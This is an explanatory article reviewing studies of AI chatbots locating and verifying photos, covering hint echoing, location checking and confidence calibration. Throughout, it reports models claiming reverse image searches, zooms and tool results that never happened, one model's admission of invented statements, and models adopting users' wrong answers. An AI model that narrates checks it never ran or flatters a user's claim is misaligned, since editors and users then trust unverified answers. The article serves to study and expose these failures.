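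Copilot listed six methods that supposedly pointed to the same photographer, including "solar position modeling" and "watermark detection", but the searches had never taken place. If six independent checks had really agreed, an editor could have safely printed the credit. The screenshot itself disproves the metadata claim, but the other claims are hard to dismiss because the tools exist and a fact-checker might well use them.

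CJR describes several cases in which chatbots misreported their own steps, but it couldn't establish how often this happens. GPT-5 sometimes did seem to run a reverse image search, so the "thorough" one it cited against the Reuters photo may or may not have taken place. Researchers can count such a claim as false only if they are certain that no search took place.

### Searches with search switched off

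Qin, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *FlagEval Findings Report*, could be certain that a claimed search never happened because they left search off. The FlagEval team, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published its results in September 2025 and later added Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The team tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly through the companies' developer interfaces. Google's interface requires developers to enable web search, and the researchers didn't.

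A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then read each question with the reasoning, the answer given and the correct answer, and filled in a questionnaire. One item was whether the reasoning included a claim to have retrieved content from a live web search, for example with the words "I searched for". No search could run, so every "yes" marks a false claim unless GPT-4.1-mini misread the text. The researchers reviewed a sample by hand and found very few clear errors.

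The table gives the share of reasoning texts that claimed a search.

| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College course problems (text) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word puzzles (text) | 4.1% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Obscure facts (text) | 40.4% | 17.3% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Location of a photo | 64.8% | 47.2% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Spatial relations in a photo | 0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0% |

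The models answered 39 questions about obscure facts, such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. For the location questions, they saw 44 photos with the instruction "Guess the location". *FlagEval Findings Report* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the location questions as around 75% in its text but 64.8% in its table. Most models answered every question four times, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered the text questions only once, so its 10.3% amounts to about four answers.

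The Gemini models claimed to have searched mainly when a person would want to look something up, and almost never for course problems or questions about which object is closer to the camera. The newer Gemini model improved on facts but not on photos. It claimed searches for photo locations about as often as its predecessor, and its geolocation score was hardly higher (71.9 against 70.2 out of 100).

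Claude Sonnet 4 never claimed to have searched, but it was much worse at locating the photos. GPT-4.1-mini classified about half of Claude's reasoning texts on the photos as presenting the answer as a guess. That share was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both of which claimed to have searched.

The comparison covers few models. The researchers couldn't read the reasoning of OpenAI's models or Grok 4 on the photo questions, so the absence of these models from the table isn't evidence that they avoid claiming checks they never made. The only other model with readable reasoning on photos, the open QVQ-72B, claimed searches in 8.0% of cases. For the Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, so some of the wording may come from the summarising.

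### The courtyard in Leuven

One of the 44 photos shows a courtyard with cobblestones, a hedge and a symmetrical façade of brick and pale stone. Gemini 2.5 Pro first sensibly narrowed the location to northern France, Belgium or the Netherlands. It then wrote, "I've executed the reverse image search successfully", and reported that Google Lens had identified the Hospice Comtesse in Lille, France. It added that Google Maps and Wikimedia Commons had confirmed the match down to the architectural details, and called the location certain "beyond a doubt".

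The courtyard is in Leuven, Belgium. The researchers ran a real reverse image search, which led directly there. If Gemini had run the check it described, the result would have corrected its answer.

The final answer to the user didn't mention a search. It named the Hospice Comtesse and cited the brick, the stone, the wooden doors and the arrangement of the windows. FlagEval's rates count claims in the reasoning. Some of these claims never reach the user, but the final answer can still express the confidence they seem to justify.

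### Zooming in and looking at maps

Gemini models also claimed to have cropped or enlarged photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro made such claims in 42.6% of its reasoning texts on photo locations. The researchers couldn't tell whether the claims were true, because neither the developer interface nor its metadata showed what had been done to the image.

The models sometimes clearly invented what they reported seeing after supposedly enlarging a photo. In one photo, a round London Underground sign is too blurry for people to read. In four separate runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash read it as Hampstead Heath, Bounds Green, Buckhurst Hill and Queensbury, all wrong. In the third run, it also claimed to have confirmed the station "with a quick search". Enlarging a blurred sign doesn't recover its letters, so these readings would be fabrications even if the software did crop the photo.

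Talreja and colleagues found the same behaviour in GeoRC and list "false tool use" among their error types. Both open and commercial models cited Google Maps, Google Street View or Google Earth, although none had any tools. One example is the Google Maps search for the Ukrainian bus stop. Another is Qwen3-VL's answer to a photo taken in Australia. The model wrote that it had examined Google Earth and seen that the place was in New Zealand, in the Canterbury region, around Featherston on the North Island. Canterbury is on the South Island, as a look at the map would have shown. They don't report how often models made such claims.

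### Why a model describes a search it can't run

Training models to use tools may be one cause. The FlagEval researchers mention that current reasoning models get some of this training, but they don't say that it causes the invented searches. A model in this training learns from transcripts in which it requests a search, receives the results and continues from there. In these transcripts, a sentence such as "the search confirms the location" follows a real result. A model trained this way can write the same sentence when it has no search tool, because it can generate the text without a result.

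The FlagEval study didn't test this explanation. It fits the finding that models claimed searches mostly on questions that invite one, but Anthropic also builds Claude Sonnet 4 to use tools, and that model claimed no searches. Ordinary text may also contribute, since published fact-checks often include phrases like "a reverse image search shows". Some claims may be little more than a figure of speech. When asked which game won a players' award in 2022, an open Qwen3 model without web access wrongly answered Elden Ring and wrote that "checking reliable sources" confirmed it. The model may have been describing an attempt to remember, but a reader would think it had checked sources.

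The surrounding software can also let a model plan a search and then answer as if the search had been run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 mostly older models simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping, and compared their answers with logs of what the tools did. Each model was supposed to write a request and wait while the software ran the tool and returned the result. But the software didn't stop the model after the request. If the model went straight on to a final answer, the software accepted the answer and never ran the tool.

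In 462 of the 469 cases where commercial models made no tool call, the model had written the request and the final answer in one go. The answer often included a guess at the tool's result, such as a temperature. By a cautious count, the share of runs ending with such an invented result ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model.

These rates depend heavily on the software. The open model Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this setup and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. A chatbot that claims a search it never made may therefore have requested one that its software didn't run.

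### Models that do have tools

Giving models tools doesn't eliminate the problem. In a small follow-up by Gurram, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 11.6% of runs with real tools, including web search, and 13.8% of runs with simulated tools.

Even a tool call that runs may return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (September 2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool for a value it couldn't otherwise know, such as a bank balance or a flight's status, and made sure the tool never supplied it. With ordinary instructions, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest by the researchers' definition, meaning that the model either stated a value the tool's reply didn't support or declined for a made-up reason, such as a policy.

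The rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error message, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value blacked out. The rate was 23.3% for garbled values and 8.1% for empty results. These figures include answers that passed on the garbled or blacked-out text as if it were the value, as well as answers that invented a new one. Only one of the 5,111 responses gave a value with a caution attached.

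The experiment used no photos, but an image search that finds no match is similar, because the search works but returns nothing. The model then has to recognise for itself that it has no evidence. Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers to 0.87% on their own tasks by requiring the model, before it answered, to write a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. None of the nine commonly used agent frameworks they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

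A model may also skip a tool that works. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, told two open models not to guess and gave them a tool that could settle each question with one call. Qwen3-32B still made an unsupported claim in 33 of 512 first responses, while Gemma 4 called the tool every time and made none. In a separate experiment, an automatic rule forced 21 additional checks. Ten of the unsupported claims were wrong and 11 were right by accident, so a correct answer didn't show that the model had checked. Bronder counted unsupported claims, not claims to have checked, so the 33 cases don't show how often Qwen would claim a check it never made.

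There is little evidence on the strongest recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a project's result files. In the same session and the same tone, it made three unsupported claims about the project, including a false account of what one of the project's scripts did. When the user objected, the model called them "statements I invented to sound complete". That is a model's account of its own behaviour, so it is poor evidence of the cause. A single session can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a recent model can report real and imaginary checks together.

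None of these 2026 studies used photos to test models with a working reverse image search, so it is unknown how often current chatbots misreport such searches.

### How to tell a logged search from a narrated one

Unlike a search the model only claims to have made, a real tool call leaves a record outside the model's prose. The model issues a request with the tool's name and input, the software runs the tool, and the result comes back as a separate entry. Developers can read these entries in the log, and chat apps often show users a shortened version, such as a search step they can open or a list of the pages found.

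The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether the model ran a tool. In Gurram's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of the tasks with a checkable answer. An automatic comparison of its wording with a description of the task passed 63.4% of its answers, but a check against the logs passed only 5.6%. People did little better when they had only the description. In a sample of 100 answers, at least two of three graders accepted eight that described a plausible result without any tool call.

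It also helps to check what the model searched for. Gurram secretly changed one detail in each model's first request, such as London to Manchester, and the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The log of such a run shows a real call, but for the wrong city. With photos, if the log contains only search terms such as "flooded street Venice", the chatbot searched using a description of the photo, even if its answer calls this a reverse image search.

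If there is no log, the user can ask the chatbot for the page where it found the photo, then open the page and compare the pictures. If there is no such page, the user can run the claimed search, as the FlagEval researchers did with the courtyard. A match to a different place disproves the answer, but finding no match is weak evidence either way.

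## What does a location suggested by the user do to the answer?

People who ask a chatbot about a photo often mention roughly where they took it. If true, a remark like "I took this near Bastille" helps narrow the location to one part of Paris, but it doesn't identify the building in the picture. Zhang and Wang built GeoContext, published in September 2026, to measure what models do with such remarks.

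Earlier benchmarks did not measure how a suggested location affects the answer. In EarthWhere, Qian and colleagues gave models hints from the original videos, such as the country, but awarded no points for anything already in the hint. This prevents models from earning points by copying the hint, but it also hides how often they copy it.

GeoContext covers 109 sites in dense, walkable parts of 30 cities, shown in street-level photos from the volunteer project Mapillary. For each site, the researchers collected up to 18 reference points between 500 metres and 6 km away. A language model that never saw the photos rated how often people would use each point to say where they are. This differs from fame, since Rosicrucian Park in San Jose gets more Wikipedia readers than the Municipal Rose Garden, but people don't navigate by it.

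Five models received a photo with the sentence "I took this photo near X" and had to name the city, area and building. The photo stayed the same while X changed. All prompts were in English.

### How often models repeat the hint

The echo rate is the share of answers that name the user's suggested location as the area or the building. It was 12.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 19.2% for Claude Opus 5, 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 24.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 42.3% for the small Qwen3-VL-8B. The suggestion may not have caused every echo, because a model might have named the same place without it. Zhang and Wang don't report how often that happened.

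How often models repeated a user's hint hardly depended on how far away the hinted location was or how many people use it as a reference point. Models repeated 27.4% of hints 0.5 to 1.5 km away, 22.1% of those 1.5 to 3 km away and 24.6% of those 3 to 6 km away. They repeated 24.4% of the reference points that everyone uses and 22.9% of those that almost nobody uses.

Zhang and Wang don't blame the models for ignoring distance, since a place's name doesn't reveal how far it is from the camera. But they consider it a failure that the models ignored whether people use a place to give directions, which a model can judge from the name. The second judgment is debatable. Someone who mentions an obscure chapel is probably standing close to it, while someone who mentions a famous square could be anywhere in the district, so an obscure hint may deserve more trust in real life. The benchmark's hints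 lacked this pattern because distance and obscurity were varied separately.

Repeating a hint causes a larger error when the hint is farther from the true location. On average, moving the hint from 0.5 to 6 km away multiplied the error by 2.8. The error would not have grown if the models had ignored the hints, and would have grown about ninefold on the same fitted line if they had always repeated them. The increase ranged from about 1.9 times for Opus 5 to 3.8 times for Haiku 4.5. Haiku's error grew faster than Qwen3-VL-8B's, although Haiku echoed the hint only about half as often. A model can also follow a hint by naming another place nearby, so the echo rate probably understates the influence of hints.

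### Photos the models can't place

Zhang and Wang call a site "legible" if at least half of the answers given without a hint were within a kilometre of the true spot, and "illegible" otherwise. The terms describe the whole scene, not just its lettering. By this measure, 44 sites were legible and 65 illegible. The typical site had only five answers without a hint, so some sites near the dividing line may be in the wrong group.

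Every model echoed more at illegible sites. The overall rate there was 29.6%, compared with 18.6% at legible ones.

The researchers also divided each answer's error by the distance between the hint and the true location. If the hint and the answer are both 2 km off, the ratio is 1, which is what a model gets by repeating the hint. With the same hint, an answer 500 metres off would give 0.25.

| Distance of the hint | Median ratio, illegible sites | Median ratio, legible sites |
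|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

About 70% of the answers at illegible sites didn't name the hint, so Zhang and Wang's summary of the result there, "the answer is the hint", is too strong. If 35% of answers were closer to the true spot than the hint, 30% repeated the hint and 35% were farther away, the median ratio would be exactly 1.00, even though most answers named somewhere else. The ratio does show that the typical answer at illegible sites was no closer to the truth than the hint when the hint was within 3 km of the true spot, and only slightly closer when the hint was farther away. A user who suggests "Bastille" and gets the same answer back may take it as confirmation, although the model has added no information.

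A similar pattern occurs with numbers. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in AI models, a suggested number had no effect on the open model gpt-oss-120B when it had learned the correct answer. When asked about invented quantities, which it couldn't have learned, it answered with almost exactly the suggested number. The distinction is less clear-cut for photos, because even an illegible one usually contains some evidence of the region.

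### True hints that lower accuracy

The table shows how often each model's answer was within a kilometre of the true spot. The figures without a hint are approximate, worked out from the differences that Zhang and Wang report.

| Model | No hint | Hint 0.5–1.5 km away | Hint 3–6 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 57% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 67% | 63.4% | 44.1% |
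| Qwen3-VL-235B | about 37% | 46.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | about 35% | 46.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 20% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Only Gemini did worse with a nearby hint than with no hint, even though the scoring favours nearby hints. A model that repeats a suggested place 800 metres from the true location is counted as correct.

Zhang and Wang found that Gemini was 8.4 points less accurate at legible sites with a nearby hint, and no other model was worse. A site counts as legible if models did well there without a hint, but some of that success was luck. To correct for this, they sorted the sites using a random half of the answers without a hint and measured accuracy without a hint on the other half. Before this correction, they thought that three models did worse.

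The conclusion that true information hurt one of the five models applies only to nearby hints. With hints from 3 to 6 km away, all five seem to have done worse than with no hint, though Haiku only slightly. A user who isn't sure how close the landmark was may therefore do better to ask without mentioning it first.

Hints also made the answers more specific. The share of answers precise enough to pinpoint a building was 3 to 4 percentage points higher with a hint than without one, although the hint contained no information about the building.

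### Does the answer form produce the echo?

A model that couldn't place a photo may have written down the only name available because the form didn't allow "unknown". Zhang and Wang suggest this explanation, and the higher echo rate at illegible sites fits it. They report no echo rate for the version of the form that allowed "unknown", so it isn't clear how many echoes would have become "unknown".

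The form's requirement to name a place can't fully explain why models repeated the hint. Without a hint, models filled in the same form with other names, so the form can't account for the accuracy they lost when a distant hint was added. They also repeated the hint in 18.6% of answers at legible sites, where they could usually place the photo unaided. Warning them that the user might be wrong made them repeat the hint less often, even though the form still required a name.

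The form therefore probably inflates the echo rate, especially for photos a model can't locate, but the hints themselves also change the answers. No one has measured how often a chatbot repeats a hint in ordinary conversation.

### Checking a claimed location

GeoContext's second task gives the model a photo and a claim that the photo was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The model must answer yes or no. Delivery and ride-hailing companies use roughly this tolerance to decide whether a driver has arrived. The false claims name places between 150 metres and 6 km away. This part of the study used 100 photos from 90 sites and collected 6,270 answers.

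Simple accuracy is misleading here, because a model that always answers "no" gets every false claim right. Zhang and Wang therefore use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a general tendency to answer yes or no. It starts with two rates:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the model accepts.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that it accepts. Each such answer is a false acceptance.

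The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 84% becomes about 1, and a rate of 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). It is 0 if the model accepts false claims as often as true ones.

Suppose a model accepts 80% of true claims (H) and 60% of false ones (F). Then z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is 0.25, so d′ is about 0.59. Response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which gives −0.55. The negative sign means the model is biased towards answering "yes".

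A stricter model that accepts 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones also has a d′ of 0.59, but its bias is +0.55. The two models are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but if four claims in five are false, the first model is right 48% of the time and the stricter one 72%.

A d′ of 1 is a modest standard. It corresponds to 69% accuracy when both kinds of case count equally, according to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses d′ to test whether models recognise individual animals. Guessing would give 50%.

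### One street away

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ at 150–300 m | d′ at 3–6 km | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
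| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |

No model reached a d′ of 1 when the false location was 150 to 300 metres from the true one, and a delivery company needs to distinguish places that close together. Gemini came closest, but its published sensitivity and bias imply that it accepted about 79% of these false claims. The figure falls to about 19% for false locations 3 to 6 km away. Opus 5 accepted about 35% of the nearest false claims, but it accepted fewer than half of the true ones.

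Which model is right more often depends on how many of the locations users suggest are true. If nine in ten are true, the overall acceptance rates imply that Haiku would be right about 75% of the time and Opus 5 only 51%, even though Opus 5 has the higher d′ at every distance. A program that always answered "yes" would be right 90% of the time.

Two control experiments tested whether the models were using the photos. When the researchers replaced the photo with a plain grey image, every model rejected every claim. When they used a street scene from another continent, the models accepted 5.0% of the claims. Haiku accepted 18.1%, while no other model exceeded 3.5%. Haiku therefore seems to make little use of the photo in this task.

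Overall, 83.8% of false acceptances came with a stated confidence of 0.8 or higher, so a company that had people check only answers below 0.8 would miss most of these errors. Opus 5 is an exception, since this rule would catch about nine in ten of its false acceptances. The results don't show how many of its correct acceptances would also need a human check.

Zhang and Wang decided in advance to call the result informative only if the average d′ was below 0.5 for the nearest places and above 1.5 for the farthest. The averages were 0.33 and 1.20, so the combined result is inconclusive by their own rule. The models differed greatly, and only Opus 5 met both conditions.

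The d′ formula also assumes that a model's evidence varies equally for true and false claims. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this didn't hold for three language models judging facts, so small differences in d′ between models with different biases may not be meaningful. Bias also depends on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether language models could identify AI-written texts, and raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. Models became more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while their sensitivity changed little. A prompt that mentioned fraud might likewise make Gemini stricter without making it better at recognising places.

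In an older test, *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) gave five models real photos from fact-checks and asked them to check three locations for each photo, one correct and two plausible but wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, with an F1 score of 81 out of 100 when it received the location as text. Its score fell to 74 when a map replaced the text and to 68 when a satellite view did. The test set had only 72 photos, and all five models are now outdated.

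### When the accompanying text is false

GeoContext's hints were true. Other studies from 2026 gave models text that contradicted the picture, and the effects were often much larger.

In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in 5,111 scenes and asked 20 models for coordinates. Signs naming places on other continents raised the median error from 282 to 1,347 km. The share of answers within 50 km of the place named on the edited sign ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

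Adding conflicting place names to a scene increased the error by 1,577 km on average. Adding unrelated text in another language increased it by 959 km, so some of the increase was due to general confusion. The prompt again forced an answer, with the instruction "Do NOT refuse". Trusting a sign is also usually sensible, since removing the original text made every model less accurate.

A user can lead a model to abandon a correct answer simply by stating a wrong one. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) took questions about pictures that five models had answered correctly and added a user's wrong answer. When the user simply stated it, the models adopted it 57.9% of the time on average, from 30.8% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 78.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. They adopted it less often when the user claimed authority (45.1%) or expressed strong conviction (about 24%). "I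 took this photo near X" is also a plain statement, but the study's questions were about clocks, medical images, mathematics and stereotypes, not locations.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, found something similar in four of the 11 older models they tested, though the difference was tiny in one of them. GPT-4o kept its correct answer only 26.4% of the time when the user insisted on a wrong one, but at least 79.6% of the time when the user gave arguments for the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also resisted arguments better than insistence, but Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted them less well, so there is no general rule about which wording is most persuasive.

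False text makes models less accurate and can steer them to a particular wrong answer, as *MC-CXR* (2026) shows with chest X-rays. When misleading text made models change a correct answer, 74.6% of the new answers matched the diagnosis that the text suggested, compared with 17.6% for misleading images. In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found that text is most harmful when it addresses the question, contradicts the picture and favours one specific wrong answer. A user who suggests the wrong location for a photo is supplying this kind of text.

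However, the effect varies greatly between models. In April and May 2026, Lai and Huang (*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, 2026) showed six models pictures of implausible scenes, each with a sentence describing something more ordinary. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26.3% without the sentence to 7.9% with it, but Qwen3-VL-Instruct's rose from 56.2% to 77.8%, perhaps because even a false sentence indicated what the question was about.

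True sentences lowered the accuracy of three of the six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 8 to 14 points, though Lai and Huang did not have people separately check that the sentences were true. Gemini 3.6 Flash similarly lost accuracy when given true hints. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the false sentences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original ones, and when GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%.

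## How well does stated confidence track correctness?

Zhang and Wang's models stated a median confidence of 0.95 when they confirmed a correct location and 0.85 when they confirmed a wrong one. Whether this difference helps a user depends on how often answers at each confidence level are right and how much the confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

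P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p.

Calibration can only be judged across many answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so one photo can't show whether a stated confidence of 80% was accurate.

### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten of equal width. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

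ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model names a location for each of 100 photos. It gives a confidence of 0.9 for 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 0.6 for the other 40, of which 20 are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
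| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

The formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction, so an underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.22. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy. In the example, where average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.56, ECE equals that gap because the model is overconfident at both confidence levels.

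When a model states nearly the same high confidence every time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is roughly that confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE mainly measures how hard the questions were. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of interactive tasks with pictures, the correlation between ECE and accuracy was −0.96, so the researchers relied mainly on plots of accuracy at each confidence level.

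### Why a fact-checker needs discrimination more

Discrimination is the degree to which a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

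In the example, the 56 right answers and 44 wrong ones form 2,464 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, the wrong one in 480, and the other 1,264 are tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (720 + 632) / 2,464, or about 0.55, which is barely better than chance.

Suppose someone recalibrates the model by replacing every stated confidence of 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.6 with 0.5. The ECE falls to 0, but the AUROC stays at 0.55 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. The model is now perfectly calibrated but hardly more useful, since 40% of its more confident answers are still wrong.

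A model can be badly calibrated even when its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it states 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one, and half its answers are wrong. Its confidence is far too high overall, but anyone who noticed the pattern could accept the answers above 0.97 and reject the rest.

A fact-checker with ten answers and time to check three needs to know which three are most doubtful. A newsroom can learn from its records that a model is right about 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, but that doesn't help it separate right answers from wrong ones given the same confidence. Calibration matters more than ranking when someone has to act on the number itself, for example to decide whether a location is certain enough to publish.

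### Self-ratings in geolocation tests

IMAGEO-Bench is one of the few geolocation benchmarks that record confidence. Each of its ten models rated its own answer from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The prompt didn't define the levels in between, and its completed example had a rating of 5. A single rating covered the whole answer, from the country down to the coordinates, so a 5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro on a street scene would be fair for the country but far too high for the city.

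A rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any percentage, so these ratings can't be used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE), only to check whether accuracy rises with the rating. Li and colleagues found that it generally did within GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They showed the ratings as coloured dots on plots of predicted against true latitude and longitude but didn't report accuracy at each rating, so it isn't clear how strong the relationship was.

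The models' confidence ratings were a poor guide for comparing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were the highest of the ten and o3's were the lowest, but the two models performed about equally well.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, right country | 92.4% | 88.7% |
| Street scenes, right city | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| Street scenes, median error | 4.2 km | 8.2 km |
| American points of interest, right city | 26.4% | 23.9% |
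| Researchers' private photos, right city | 58.7% | 60.8% |

A confidence rating of 3 from o3 may therefore indicate the same accuracy as a 5 from Gemini. A user who asks both chatbots and believes the one with the higher rating will mostly follow Gemini, regardless of which is right. In some comparisons, the model with higher stated confidence was also more accurate. For example, GPT-4.1 gave much higher confidence ratings than GPT-4.1 mini and was more accurate.

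Xu and colleagues later ran the same benchmark on Geo-R1, the model they trained to match street-level panoramas with satellite images. They plot the results with the same coloured dots and write that Geo-R1 "generally exhibits higher confidence in its own answers", but they give no calibration score.

Some extra confidence would be justified, because Geo-R1 named the right city for 32.7% of street scenes, compared with 27.7% for the model it was built from. But o3 named the right city more often than Geo-R1 and had a median error of 8.2 km against Geo-R1's 69.4 km, even though o3's confidence ratings were the lowest in the original test. Geo-R1 named the right city for only 10.2% of the American photos, so a high confidence rating for the city would usually be wrong there. Geo-R1's training reward did not depend on whether its stated confidence was accurate.

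*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, March 2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE) for models asked to infer both where and when photos were taken. Its benchmark has 1,455 photos from 80 countries, chosen to contain few landmarks and little text. For commercial models, ECE ranged from 0.021 to 0.042 for the continent and from 0.038 to 0.063 for the phase of daylight, such as morning or sunset. It reached 0.095 to 0.110 for open models. Every model was overconfident about the finer details of time.

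These errors are surprisingly small. GPT-5-mini identified the phase of daylight correctly for 44.6% of the photos, so an ECE of at most 0.063 means that its average confidence was no higher than about 51%. In other tests, VLMs' stated confidence is much higher than this, even on questions they often get wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would express suitable doubt in an ordinary conversation. An ECE for the continent also doesn't show how reliable a chatbot's confidence in a street would be.

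Wasi and colleagues also compared their benchmark with five earlier geolocation tests of language models. They found no calibration data in four and gave the fifth, IMAGEO-Bench, partial credit. Bellingcat's October 2026 test of the newest models asked only for coordinates, so it can't show whether their stated confidence has become more reliable.

### Evidence from other picture questions

Other tasks provide more evidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) were among the first to prompt VLMs to state their confidence, and found severe overconfidence on a Japanese-language set of just 39 images. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison of ten models. Each model reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

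The table shows five of the models on three of the benchmarks: factual questions about pictures (Visual SimpleQA), college-level questions (MMMU-Pro) and mathematics with diagrams (MathVision).

| Model | Facts: right | Facts: ECE | College: right | College: ECE | Maths: right | Maths: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.6% | 0.085 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 66.5% | 0.069 | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
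| o1 | 70.6% | 0.145 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1% | 0.275 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6% | 0.371 | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). By this calculation, GPT-4.1's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions, averaging about 97% on both the college questions and the mathematics. It got 65% of the college questions right but only 43% of the mathematics questions.

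o3's confidence did respond. Its average must have been at least 69% on the college questions and at most 67% on the mathematics, because ECE limits how far average confidence can be from accuracy. This also puts o3's low self-ratings in IMAGEO-Bench in a better light. It named the wrong city for 58% of the street scenes, so modest ratings may have been the accurate ones.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to work with the picture while reasoning, instead of only writing about it. The comparison can't establish this because these were the only two strong models of that kind at the time, and both came from OpenAI, which hasn't published how it trained them. o4-mini was also badly calibrated on the mathematics. The older o1, which reasons mainly in text, was better calibrated than GPT-4.1 on all three benchmarks, so training in reasoning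 may help even without images.

Confidence also tends to be less reliable when the evidence is a picture. Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problems as images and as text, such as a function drawn as a graph or written as a formula. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.431 for images and 0.200 for text, and GPT-4.1's was 0.216 and 0.131. o3 was an exception, with 0.037 for images and 0.081 for text. Calibration also got worse when the question was part of the image, as in an uploaded screenshot.

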